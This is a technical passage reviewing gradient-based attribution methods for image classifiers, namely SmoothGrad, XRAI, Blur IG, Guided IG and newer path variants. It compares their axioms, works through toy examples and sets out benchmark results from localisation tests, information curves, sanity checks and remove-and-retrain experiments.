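$$F(x_1,x_2) = \sin(x_1) + 0.1\,\sin(100\,x_2)$$

at (0, 0). The first feature can move the output by up to 1 in either direction and the second by only 0.1, but the second acts over much shorter distances. The plain gradient is 1 for x₁ and 10 for x₂. With σ = 0.01, SmoothGrad gives 1.0 and 6.1, so x₂ still leads. With σ = 0.05 it gives 1.0 and practically 0.

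Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, describe this as a band-pass filter. Taking a gradient amplifies rapid variation in the function and adding noise damps it, so each noise level brings out a different range of frequencies. They prove that a variant of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients can give contradictory results when σ changes. They also propose setting σ to the noise level whose filter best matches the frequencies in the model. Users then don't have to choose σ themselves, which could mean adjusting it until the map looks right, but the map still emphasises one range of frequencies.

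### Where smoothing helped and where it hurt

In their 2021 paper on Guided IG, Kapishnikov and colleagues measured how SmoothGrad changed IG's localisation scores. The score is the probability that a random pixel inside the hand-marked area ranks above a random pixel outside it, so a random ranking scores 0.5 on average. They used a black baseline and also scored an edge detector, which does not use the model.

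| Model | IG | IG with SmoothGrad | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.629 | 0.742 | 0.611 |
| ImageNet, Inception | 0.655 | 0.773 | 0.610 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.669 | 0.781 | 0.611 |
| Open Images, ResNet | 0.557 | 0.662 | 0.606 |
| Retinal photographs | 0.833 | 0.637 | 0.643 |

Smoothing raised the score by more than 0.1 on every model for ordinary photographs. On the retinal model it lowered the score by almost 0.2, to slightly below the edge detector's. The signs of diabetic eye disease are small lesions, and Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest that sparser maps may suit such images better.

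The noise may also lead SmoothGrad to assign credit to the black surround, as random baselines may on these photographs. The paper tests neither explanation. A developer who had tried SmoothGrad only on ordinary photographs would have had no warning of this failure.

### A decisive pixel with no credit

XRAI was motivated by a different problem, which Kapishnikov and colleagues illustrated in 2019 with artificial two-pixel images. Each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 255, and the score is 1 when both equal 127. At every other point of a 20-by-20 grid, the score is a random number between 0 and 0.5, with smooth interpolation between grid points. When both pixels are at 127, a small change to either makes the score drop sharply, so an attribution method should give both pixels some credit.

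The gradient is zero at the peak, so plain gradients and gradient times input assign both pixels zero attribution. IG does better, but for some of the random functions it assigns zero to one of the two pixels.

A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose the score consists of a narrow, symmetric peak of height 1 at (127, 127) and a plateau of height ½ far from it. The plateau covers the points where x₂ is above 30 and x₁ is below 60, and its edges slope slightly so that gradients exist. With the peak alone, IG would give each pixel ½. But the straight line from black enters the plateau at (30, 30), when x₂ passes 30, and leaves it at (60, 60), when x₁ passes 60. IG adds ½ to x₂ for the rise in score and subtracts ½ from x₁ for the fall. In total, x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1, although the plateau has no effect on the score near the input.

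The sum is still correct, because the plateau adds to one pixel what it takes from the other. The two attributions add up to 1 minus the score of the black image, which can be as high as 0.5 in this test, rather than always to 1.0 as Kapishnikov and colleagues state.

The zero may not be a mistake, because IG explains the whole difference between the black image and the input, and the plateau is part of the model's behaviour between them. Kapishnikov and colleagues reply that behaviour so far from the input should not affect the explanation, since it may depend on accidents such as the model's random initial weights.

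The example is weaker support for summing over regions than it first appears, because its region is the whole image and completeness guarantees only the sum over all the pixels. Summing over a smaller region helps only if the region contains both the pixels that gain credit and the pixels that lose it. If x₁ belonged to a dog and x₂ to the lawn behind it, the totals for the dog and the lawn would be as misleading as the individual attributions.

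### How XRAI builds its regions

XRAI first divides the image into segments of similar colour, using a standard segmentation algorithm. To avoid depending on one setting, it repeats the division at six scales, from many small segments to a few large ones, and drops segments of fewer than 20 pixels. Segments from different scales overlap, and their total area is about six times that of the image. XRAI then widens every segment by 5 pixels, because attributions often fall on both sides of a thin edge and belong together.

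Next it computes IG from a black and a white baseline, which gives an attribution Aᵢ for each pixel. It starts with an empty mask M and calculates a gain for every segment s, the average attribution of the pixels that the segment would add:

$$g_s = \frac{1}{|s \setminus M|}\sum_{i \in s \setminus M} A_i.$$

XRAI adds the segment with the highest gain to the mask, recalculates the gains and repeats until the mask covers the image or no segments remain. It ranks pixels by the order in which they enter the mask. For its published scores, the paper used a variant that averages over the whole mask after a segment is added, although it notes that the version above can work better.

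Suppose a bird's head has 100 pixels whose attributions total 0.10, and a larger segment covers the whole bird, with 500 pixels and a total of 0.30. Their gains are 0.0010 and 0.0006, so the head is added first. The larger segment would then add only 400 new pixels, with a total of 0.20, so its gain falls to 0.0005. A patch of sky with 1,000 pixels and a total of 0.05 has a gain of 0.00005, so it is added after both.

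XRAI keeps the signs of the attributions when it sums them over a region, which helps when an image contains two classes. Kapishnikov and colleagues describe a photograph of a cat and a dog. With the cat alone, the model's probability for "cat" is close to 1.0, and adding the dog lowers it to 0.6. Individual pixels on both animals have large gradients, so a map of absolute values highlights both. But the attributions sum to a positive number over the cat and a negative number over the dog, so XRAI ranks the dog low when it explains "cat".

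### The accuracy and softmax information curves

To compare XRAI with other methods, Kapishnikov and colleagues devised the SIC, used above to compare baselines, and the accuracy information curve (AIC). For both, a program starts with a blurred copy of the photograph and restores the original pixels in the order the map ranks them. At each stage, it runs the classifier on the partly restored image. It also estimates how much information the image contains by compressing it losslessly and dividing the file size by that of the original photograph, compressed the same way.

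The SIC plots the model's probability for the original label, divided by its probability on the full photograph, against the amount of information. The AIC instead plots the share of images the model classifies correctly. The score is the area under the curve, so a map scores well if it restores the model's confidence or accuracy with little information.

Starting from a blurred image avoids the hard edges that come from cutting out part of a photograph and pasting it on black. The researchers used file size rather than pixel count because a few pixels along an outline, as in a sketch, can reveal more than the same number from a patch of fur.

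Measuring information by file size favors region methods, however. Isolated sharp pixels on a blurred background compress badly, so a speckled map reaches a given file size after revealing fewer pixels, even if they are the right ones. On ResNet50, the edge detector also scored higher on the AIC (0.552) than IG with a black baseline (0.527), so small differences in these scores mean little.

### XRAI against Grad-CAM

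The main competing method to XRAI in these tests was Grad-CAM. It weights each feature map of a late convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the coarse result to the size of the image. Every XRAI result in the table uses black and white baselines.

| Test | XRAI | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
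| SIC, ResNet50 (2019) | 0.749 | 0.760 |
| SIC, Inception (2019) | 0.720 | 0.703 |
| AIC, ResNet50 (2019) | 0.728 | 0.727 |
| AIC, Inception (2019) | 0.727 | 0.724 |
| Localisation, ImageNet (2019) | 0.836 | 0.742 |
| SIC, ImageNet with MobileNet (2021) | 0.671 | 0.691 |
| SIC, ImageNet with Inception (2021) | 0.736 | 0.739 |
| SIC, ImageNet with ResNet (2021) | 0.755 | 0.763 |
| SIC, Open Images with ResNet (2021) | 0.843 | 0.662 |
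| Localisation, retinal model (2021) | 0.810 | 0.837 |

The 2019 paper claims better results than other saliency methods, but Grad-CAM had a higher SIC than XRAI on ResNet50. In 2021, Grad-CAM was slightly ahead on all three ImageNet models. Both region-based methods were far above IG alone, which scored 0.575 on ResNet50 in 2019 with the same two baselines. On ImageNet, then, coarse maps score higher than speckled ones on the information curves, but the curves do not distinguish XRAI from Grad-CAM.

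XRAI's clear wins are in localisation on ImageNet and in the SIC on Open Images. Grad-CAM tends to highlight one spot and expand it, and when there are several objects it often highlights the area between them, whereas XRAI can mark each object separately. This may explain the large gap on Open Images, whose photographs often show several objects. The localisation result is less impressive than it looks, because the test measures how well a method recovers the shape of the object, and XRAI already gets object-shaped pieces from a segmentation algorithm that follows the edges in the photograph.

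### What a readable map loses

XRAI's segmentation algorithm does not use the model, so segment borders follow changes in colour even where these don't match the area the model relies on. If a classifier relies on only half of a uniformly coloured patch, XRAI may highlight the whole patch. The problem is worst for tiny features. A lesion of 4 by 5 pixels is just large enough to form its own segment, but widening it by 5 pixels on every side makes it cover about ten times its original area. This may partly explain why, with a black baseline, XRAI lowered IG's localisation score on the retinal model from 0.833 to 0.793.

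A drawback of SmoothGrad is that its map describes a smoothed version of the model instead of the real one. To measure this effect, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues compared how fine-grained the maps were before and after smoothing. In a small convolutional network, their measure fell by about a quarter, from 0.390 to 0.286. In ResNet50 it fell by only 6%, and in a vision transformer, an image model built on attention, it barely changed (0.222 to 0.221). The need for smoothing and the size of this drawback therefore depend heavily on the architecture.

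The measure uses the plain gradient as the ground truth, so plain gradients have no gap by definition, even where saturation makes them useless. The small network produced clean maps without any averaging when trained with rounded-off ReLUs. Its plain gradients then scored 0.202, and they described the model itself. Only developers who can still choose how to train the network have this option.

Averaging may also blur a feature's location. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), a paper on weather forecasting, argues that in attention layers, input noise can move parts of the attribution map as well as change their strength. A pixel-by-pixel average would then spread one sharp feature over several positions.

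In recent tests on medical images, different methods came first. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) compared seven methods on 500 images of skin lesions, measuring the overlap between the highlighted area and the outlined lesion at 19 cut-offs. XRAI scored 0.184, LIME 0.141, IG with SmoothGrad 0.117, Grad-CAM 0.115 and plain IG 0.061. XRAI also led on lesions classed as small, with 0.106 against 0.083 for IG with SmoothGrad, though these lesions could cover up to about 7% of the image. The ranking depended on the cut-off; for example, LIME beat XRAI at a high one.

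The test favoured XRAI in several ways. It gave higher scores to maps that filled the whole outline, although the classifier might have used only the lesion's border. It also rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1, so a few extreme pixels could push the rest of a speckled map below the cut-off. Plain IG ran with only 25 steps, which may have been too few.

In a stronger design, researchers construct the task so that they know where the evidence lies. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, used about 45,000 brain scans to train networks to predict measurements of single brain regions, such as the volume of the caudate nucleus. They first corrected the measurements so that they were specific to the region. When they removed the region from the scans, the predictions became almost worthless, which confirmed that the networks had no other source of information.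 SmoothGrad, applied to plain gradients, consistently located the right regions, including in a harder task in which the networks estimated the total damage from scattered lesions. Grad-CAM often missed the region.

On ImageNet photographs the order reversed, and Grad-CAM did better than SmoothGrad. According to Siegel and colleagues, this happened because brain scans lack the sharply outlined objects found in photographs, and their relevant signals are often faint and diffuse. XRAI's segments also depend on such outlines, so its scores on photographs are weak evidence that it would work on brain scans.

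## Changing the integration path: Blur IG, Guided IG and later variants

SmoothGrad and XRAI reduce speckle by averaging or summing attributions. Other researchers blamed the straight-line path for the speckle and replaced it. Every path γ(t) from the baseline to the input gives attributions with the same total, F(x) − F(x′). The path determines how that total is divided among the features, because it sets which intermediate images the model processes and which pixels are changing at each one.

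### How noise builds up along the straight line

In the three-pixel model F = x₁ + 10(1 − x₁)(x₂ − x₃), x₂ and x₃ have strong, opposite effects that vanish once x₁ reaches 1. On the straight line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), x₂ always equals x₃, so the output equals x₁. IG still attributes 1 to x₁, 5 to x₂ and −5 to x₃. A path that raises x₁ first and then the other two gives attributions of 1, 0 and 0.

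Kapishnikov and colleagues argued in their 2021 paper on Guided IG that much the same happens in image classifiers, whose gradients can stay large after the score has levelled off. Gradients at different steps tended to point in similar directions, so the contributions of irrelevant derivatives accumulated over many steps instead of cancelling.

### Blur IG

Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, proposed a path that starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and sharpens it step by step. Let L(α) be the image after a Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, and let α set the width of the filter. Then

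$$\mathrm{BlurIG}_i(x) = \int_{\infty}^{0} \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(L(\alpha)\bigr)\,\frac{dL_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

The second factor is the rate at which pixel i changes with the blur. It equals a quarter of the Laplacian of the blurred image, which measures how much a pixel differs from its immediate surroundings. At each level of blur, attribution therefore goes to pixels that differ from their surroundings and to which the model's output is sensitive.

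Blur IG places attributions in scale as well as in position. For a photograph of a steel arch bridge, most of the attribution arose as the blur's standard deviation fell from 6 to 3. For a Maltese dog, most arose between 3 and 0, presumably because telling breeds apart requires fine detail. Dogs and bridges fill about the same part of the frame in these photographs, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. The method also works on sound. When a network labelled a violin recording both "violin" and "music", Blur IG traced "violin" to high frequencies and "music" to low ones.

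The argument for blurring comes from scale-space theory, which studies images at successive levels of detail. A path from an image to an uninformative one should only remove features, since otherwise the model may respond to something that was never in the image. The theory's causality axiom requires that increasing the blur never makes a bright spot brighter or a dark spot darker. Only the Gaussian filter satisfies this axiom while also treating all directions alike, changing continuously with scale and making two successive blurs equal to one larger blur. Fading to black breaks the axiom because it darkens dark spots, and fading to random noise is worse because it creates new spots.

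However, the axiom restricts only pixel values, so a network can still recognise an object that isn't in the image. Xu and colleagues looked at the last wrong label on each path before the network settled on the right one. For lemons on the blur path, it was most often "ping-pong ball". Over 100 classes, the blur path's wrong labels were closer to the correct ones in a standard hierarchy of concepts than those on IG's path from random noise (an average distance of 8.59 against 9.17). The difference was only just statistically significant in their test.

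The Blur IG paper's best evidence is an image of a container that the network labelled "eggnog". Blur IG highlighted the printed label, while IG and Grad-CAM highlighted the top of the container. The network classified similar containers without the print as "water jug", which supports Blur IG. The gains on the localisation test were small. Blur IG scored 0.738 on ImageNet, against 0.729 for IG with black and white baselines, and 0.831 on 141 retinal photographs, against 0.828 for IG with a black baseline. IG with random baselines did better on another measure of overlap with the marked lesions, scoring 0.344 against Blur IG's 0.293.

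### Is the blurred image a baseline?

Blur IG spares the user from choosing a baseline colour, but its attributions still add up to the score of the photograph minus the score of its most blurred copy. For the purposes of completeness, that copy is a baseline, although Xu and colleagues present the method as needing none. The user still has to choose the maximum blur, and the copy keeps the photograph's overall colour. If a classifier recognises lemons partly by an overall yellow, that yellow is present at both ends of the path and receives little attribution. Xu and colleagues note that Blur IG is biased towards shape, while IG is biased towards colours that contrast with the baseline.

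Most of Blur IG's improvement over ordinary IG may come from its baseline. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured a classifier's confidence while pixels were restored, highest-ranked first, and while they were deleted in the same order. Each map's score was the first measurement minus the second. On ImageNet photographs and the network ResNet18, Blur IG scored 0.312 and ordinary IG with a black baseline scored 0.159. In a separate run on 500 photographs, IG along the usual straight line scored 0.156 from a black baseline and 0.304 from a blurred copy of the photograph, so on this test the blurred baseline accounted for nearly all of the gain.

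### Guided IG

Guided IG lets the model shape the path. Ideally, the path would minimise the noise term

$$\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \int_0^1 \left|\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(\gamma(t)\bigr)\,\gamma_i'(t)\right| dt,$$

which adds up all contributions regardless of sign. Finding the minimum would require knowing the model's output everywhere, so Kapishnikov and colleagues use a greedy shortcut:

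1. Compute the gradient at the current image, which at first is the baseline.
2. Among the pixels that have not reached their final values, select the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients.
3. Move only these pixels towards their final values, until the total distance left to the input has fallen by one step's share. If they all arrive early, select the next 10% using the same gradient.
4. Multiply each pixel's movement by its gradient, add the product to its attribution, and return to the first step.

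Pixels with large gradients move later, because their gradients may have shrunk by then. In the three-pixel model, moving only the pixels with the smallest gradient at each moment raises x₁ to 0.9. By then the gradients of x₂ and x₃ have fallen from 10 to 1, so these two move next, and x₁ finishes last. The attributions are 1, 1 and −1, and the noise term falls from 11 on the straight line to 3. Raising x₁ all the way first would have reduced the noise term to 1, but a greedy rule chooses each step using only the current gradients.

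The Guided IG path can stray far from the straight line. Images along it then have some pixels at their final colour while others are still black, like the images that the Shapley value requires, and the network may respond oddly to them. Kapishnikov and colleagues therefore added anchor points. They divide the straight line into equal segments and run Guided IG on each one, which forces the path back to the line at every anchor. With many anchors the result approaches IG. They suggest 20 as a default.

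They also devised a test that needs no human annotation. Every path from an image back to itself has a reverse path with opposite attributions, so each pixel's average attribution over all such paths is zero. For each of 200 photographs, they took 50 random round trips through two random points and measured how far the summed attributions were from zero. On three networks, the mean squared error for IG was between 3.6 and 5.2 times that for Guided IG. This shows that the algorithm works as intended, but it is weak evidence of accuracy, because Guided IG is designed to keep individual contributions small, and smaller contributions leave smaller errors on a round trip.

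Guided IG's main drawback is that it is slow. IG's intermediate images are known in advance, so a graphics processor can handle many at once. In Guided IG, each image depends on the gradient at the previous one, so the steps for one photograph must run in sequence. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, measured 31.7 milliseconds per step for Guided IG, compared with 9.4 for Blur IG and 1.6 for IG.

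The table adds Guided IG and Blur IG to the localisation scores from 2021. The IG variants start from black.

| Method | ImageNet, Inception | Open Images, ResNet | Retinal photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Blur IG | 0.662 | 0.619 | 0.830 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.761 | 0.474 | 0.837 |
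| XRAI with IG | 0.765 | 0.631 | 0.793 |
| XRAI with Guided IG, no anchors | 0.829 | 0.718 | 0.630 |
| XRAI with Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.819 | 0.719 | 0.831 |

On ordinary photographs, Guided IG improves on both IG and Blur IG, and it also improves XRAI's regions. On retinal photographs it fails without anchors, scoring below the edge detector (0.643). With random baselines its score drops to 0.510, which is practically chance. With twenty anchors it has the best result in the column, though on only 165 images. Kapishnikov and colleagues do not explain the failure, and a user without marked lesions to check against would not have noticed it.

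On the softmax information curve with Inception, Guided IG scored 0.516 without anchors and 0.551 with 40 anchors, while IG scored 0.499. On the same metric for Open Images, Guided IG without anchors scored lower than IG (0.634 against 0.694).

### Which axioms survive

Blur IG's path depends on the image but not on the model, so the method satisfies linearity. It also satisfies completeness, dummy and implementation invariance. It does not preserve symmetry, because a white pixel inside a white patch brightens earlier on the path than a lone white pixel on black. The two pixels therefore get different attributions even in a model that multiplies their values. Xu and colleagues argue that the symmetry axiom does not account for where features are and only makes sense for inputs without geometry, such as text.

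Pixels can also reverse direction on the blur path. Suppose a black image of 10 by 10 pixels contains one white pixel. When the image is fully blurred, every pixel has the value 0.01. As it sharpens, a neighbour of the white pixel brightens to about 0.1 and then returns to black, and it can receive credit along the way. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that completeness does not guarantee sensitivity (a) on such paths. The axiom does not apply when the starting image is fully blurred, because no image can differ from its own average in just one pixel. An advantage of the reversals is that a pixel can receive credit even if it matches the starting image, which IG never allows.

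In Guided IG, each pixel moves only towards its final value, and a pixel already at that value does not move. If the input differs from the baseline in a single feature, only that feature moves, so completeness guarantees sensitivity (a). Dummy and implementation invariance hold because the method uses only gradients, and Kapishnikov and colleagues prove that it preserves symmetry. They left additivity, the main part of linearity, for further study.

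Guided IG does not satisfy linearity. Take the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). For x₁x₂, the two gradients stay equal, so both features move together and each gets ½. For 2x₁, x₁ gets 2 and x₂ gets 0. Linearity would therefore give 2½ to x₁ and ½ to x₂ for the sum, x₁x₂ + 2x₁. But at the baseline, the sum's gradient is 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so Guided IG moves x₂ first, while x₁ is still 0 and x₂ has no effect. It gives 3 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. The derivative with respect to x₂ is the same in x₁x₂ and in the sum, yet the attribution of x₂ changes, which the lemma of Lundstrom and colleagues rules out for any method that satisfies linearity and dummy. In practice, the explanation of an average of several models is no longer the average of their explanations.

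Guided IG's attributions also depend on the features' units. For x₁ + 2x₂ + x₁x₂ between the same points, x₁ has the smaller gradient and moves first, and the attributions are 1 and 3. Measuring x₂ on a scale from 0 to 4 instead reduces its gradient from 2 to ½, so x₂ moves first and both attributions become 2. IG gives 1½ and 2½ on either scale. This dependence hardly matters for pixels, which share a scale, but it would for a table of ages and incomes.

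### Paths through realistic images and coarse-to-fine paths

Darkened or half-finished photographs are unlike anything in the training data, so several methods keep the path close to realistic images using a generative model, which turns images into short codes and back. According to Kim and colleagues, enhanced IG (2020) follows a straight line between codes, and manifold IG (2024) follows a shortest path that takes account of how the images change. A 2024 method uses a diffusion model for the same purpose, and one from 2026 combines such a path with Guided IG's selection of pixels.

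Kim and colleagues tested enhanced IG and manifold IG on three datasets with three networks each. On their restore-and-delete score, enhanced IG beat ordinary IG in three of the nine settings, and manifold IG did so in two. Kim and colleagues developed a competing method, but their results suggest that realistic intermediate images alone do not improve the ranking of pixels. The path still began at a black image, which is itself unrealistic.

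Their own method, spectral IG, appeared in May 2026. It treats the difference between input and baseline as a matrix of numbers, one matrix per colour channel, and splits it by singular value decomposition into simple patterns:

$$x - x' = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}.$$

Each pattern is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, and σₖ is its strength. The path gradually adds the strong patterns first and the weak ones later, with some overlap. In natural images, the strong patterns tend to hold the broad layout and the weak ones texture and noise. Kim and colleagues justify this order by noting that the sum of the first k patterns, weighted by strength, is the closest rank-k approximation to the whole difference. They add that this does not show that the attributions are faithful to the model.

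The path depends only on the image and the baseline, so the method still satisfies linearity. Kim and colleagues also state that it preserves symmetry, but they prove a different property, that rotating or mirroring the image rotates or mirrors the map in the same way if these changes don't affect the model's output. The method violates the 2017 symmetry axiom. Consider a square of four pixels, all white except the bottom right. The strongest pattern alone puts the top left pixel at 1.17, the other two white pixels at 0.72 and the black one at 0.45, and the second pattern corrects them to 1, 1, 1 and 0. If the path adds the patterns strictly one after the other and the model multiplies the two top pixels, the left one gets 0.28 and the right one 0.72, whereas IG gives each ½.

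Spectral IG had the highest score in seven of the nine settings, including all three on ImageNet. On ResNet18, it scored 0.342 on ImageNet, compared with 0.312 for Blur IG and 0.251 for Guided IG. It took only 16% longer than IG. On text, its default setting did worse than IG in three of four tests, because the strong patterns in a matrix of word embeddings have no meaning comparable to those in an image.

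### Reweighting the steps

Two further methods can keep the straight line and change how each step's credit is divided. At every step they take the actual change in the output, ΔF, and share it among the features with weights that add up to 1. Important-direction integration (2023), as Myana and colleagues describe it, makes the weights proportional to the squared partial derivatives gᵢ². Entropy-regularised IG, their own method from November 2026, uses

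$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)},$$

where the temperature τ, normally 3, controls how evenly the credit spreads. The formula gives the most even weights that still put a required amount of emphasis on large gradients.

In both methods the attributions sum to the change in the function's output for any number of steps, but the individual attributions mean something different from IG's. For x₁ − x₂ at (2, 1) with a zero baseline, IG gives 2 to x₁ and −1 to x₂. Both new methods give ½ to each, so a feature that lowers the score receives positive credit. Neither method accounts for how far a feature moved. For x₁ + x₂ between (0, 1) and (1, 1), only x₁ changes, but x₂ still gets half the credit.

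Entropy-regularised IG also breaks the dummy axiom, because its weights are never zero. For a model that returns x₁ and ignores x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), it assigns 42% of the credit to x₂ at the default temperature.

Myana and colleagues report that the method's maps were on average about 55 times as stable under small changes to the input as those of the next-best method. The maps' noise score was 6.7 to 10.5 points higher than the runner-up's. With τ = 3, however, a pixel with a partial derivative of 0.1 gets only 0.3% more credit than a pixel that has no effect on the model's output. As τ grows, the map approaches a uniform grey, which is perfectly stable and noise-free but contains no information about the model. The noise score is the negative logarithm of a variance, so dividing every attribution by 1,000 raises it by 6 points.

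Tests that use only the order of the pixels avoid this problem. On these tests, entropy-regularised IG beat the best competitor by an average of only 0.44%.

### Do better scores mean more faithful maps?

In the three-pixel model, x₂ and x₃ affect the output in the darker images between baseline and input, but not at the input. Attributions of 1, 0 and 0 look like the better explanation because they match the model's behaviour at the input, but a path that avoids the influence of x₂ and x₃ gives this cleaner map by leaving out what the model does along the way. Whether that behaviour is noise depends on whether the user wants to know about the darker images, and a score for tidiness or overlap with an object doesn't measure that.

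The scores also conflict. In tests by Kim and colleagues, deleting the pixels that Guided IG ranked highest hurt all three ImageNet classifiers more than deleting those that IG ranked highest. Myana and colleagues ran a similar test on six other networks and found the opposite on all six. Both teams used black baselines and 200 steps. In Myana and colleagues' tests, important-direction integration beat IG on all six networks when the highest-ranked pixels were restored first, but its maps overlapped less than IG's with the outlined objects on all six. The overlap test rescales maps in the same way as the skin-lesion test described earlier, which penalizes maps with a few extreme pixels.

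Even within one test, the order of the methods changes with the baseline. These are the restore-and-delete scores of Kim and colleagues for ResNet18 on 500 photographs:

| Baseline | IG | Guided IG | Spectral IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.156 | 0.254 | 0.345 |
| Average colour | 0.272 | 0.332 | 0.325 |
| Blurred copy | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.314 |

Spectral IG scores more than twice as high as IG when the baseline is a black image. When the baseline is a blurred copy of the input, the two score almost the same and Guided IG scores lowest. Much of the new paths' apparent advantage therefore comes from using black, which is a poor baseline.

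FunnyBirds, a benchmark of artificial birds built from separate parts, comes closer to testing faithfulness, because a program can remove a beak or a wing cleanly and record how the model's output changes. Myana and colleagues report seven scores on each of three networks, and plain IG beat both Blur IG and Guided IG on 20 of the 21. One score compares the importance a map gives each part with the drop in the model's output when that part is removed, and 0.5 means no correlation. On ResNet-50, IG scored 0.59, Blur IG 0.440 and Guided IG 0.437, so the two newer methods ranked the parts slightly worse than chance. IG's individual scores all have two decimals and the others three, which suggests that Myana and colleagues took the IG scores from an earlier publication, which may have used different settings.

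## Experimental tests of attribution maps

The correct attributions are unknown, so researchers test maps indirectly. One test erases the highest-ranked pixels, but, as noted earlier, the network was not trained on images with missing pixels. To measure how much this matters, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the first drop therefore came from the unfamiliarity of the images rather than from lost information.

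Later tests change the network, the training data or the input in a way that has a predictable effect on a good map.

### Randomising weights and labels

If a map explains what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input (in 17 stages for Inception v3). They compared maps by rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank the pixels identically and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

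Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. SmoothGrad, applied to gradients, also changed substantially when the labels were random. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed when the weights were random. With IG, the bird in the photograph was still visible after several stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high, but the correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. When the labels were shuffled, the signs in IG maps of handwritten digits changed but the digit stayed visible, and Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate one.

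The digit stays visible because of the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ. In a linear model with a black baseline, the attributions are wᵢxᵢ, so random weights produce a noisy copy of the image. (The paper's formula mistakenly includes an extra factor of ½, which does not affect the argument.) The architecture also contributes, since even a single random 3-by-3 filter followed by ReLUs and a sum produces maps that resemble an edge detector's output. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active, and that pattern is constant in uniform areas and changes at edges.

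Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of IG's three inventors, had already replied to a workshop version of this work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). Their reply, *A Note about*, blamed two choices in the analysis, taking absolute values and counting black pixels. Black pixels make up nearly 80% of a typical digit image, and IG with a black baseline gives them zero attribution whatever the network computes. When two otherwise random maps share zeros at half their positions, the rank correlation of their absolute values already exceeds 0.8.

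On 50 digits, leaving out the black pixels lowered the correlation from nearly 1.0 to about 0.4, and keeping the signs of the attributions lowered it to 0.0. The remaining 0.4 comes from the digit's own brightness, since two maps made by multiplying one digit by different random numbers correlate at 0.424 on average. As the weights become random, the score for the original label collapses, so by completeness the sum of the attributions shrinks towards zero. Sundararajan and Taly also point out that the usual rescaling for display hides this warning sign.

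The two sides largely agree on the numbers. IG's signed attributions depend on the learned weights, but a map of their absolute values can look much the same for a random network. Sundararajan and Taly claimed only that the workshop paper had not shown the methods to be untrustworthy, and they agreed that visualizing attributions needed more work. *Sanity Checks* then reported correlations for signed attributions and for their absolute values.

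One can also drop the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which leaves the average gradient along the path, but this average no longer satisfies completeness. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) dropped the factor and found that IG's maps then changed when the weights were randomized, although the result depended on how the random weights were drawn. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient times input to remove the same leftover outline.

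Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the test. When an image contains only a digit, the maps for a random network and a trained one may both reasonably highlight the digit. Their similarity then results from the task, so it isn't evidence about the method. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the right map differs from the one a random network would give. In one, each image pairs two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determines the label. On this task, guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, highlighted the espresso and passed.

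They did not test IG, and their objection probably helps IG less, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ stays in the map whatever the task. The outline of a bright baboon on a black baseline would still appear. But their broader conclusion, that passing the test is only weak evidence for a method, seems right, since a map can depend on the weights and still be wrong about what they do.

### Removing pixels and retraining

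Hooker and colleagues turned their observation about damaged images into a benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain). An attribution method ranks the pixels of every training and test image. ROAR then replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour and trains a new ResNet-50 from scratch on the modified images, five times. If the method found the informative pixels, the new networks should do badly, so lower accuracy is better. The table gives their accuracy on a dataset of bird species and a dataset of dishes, with 90% of the pixels removed.

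| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.65% | 84.54% |
| Random | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| Edge detector | 44.33% | 69.58% |
| Plain gradient | 56.08% | 78.36% |
| IG | 60.30% | 80.87% |
| IG with SmoothGrad | 64.54% | 82.90% |
| IG with squared SmoothGrad | 14.93% | 27.81% |
| IG with VarGrad | 16.43% | 25.15% |

Removing the 90% of pixels that IG ranked highest left accuracy on the food images less than four percentage points below normal. Removing pixels at random lowered accuracy more. SmoothGrad made IG worse and took fifteen times the computation, while two close relatives of SmoothGrad did far better than all the other methods.

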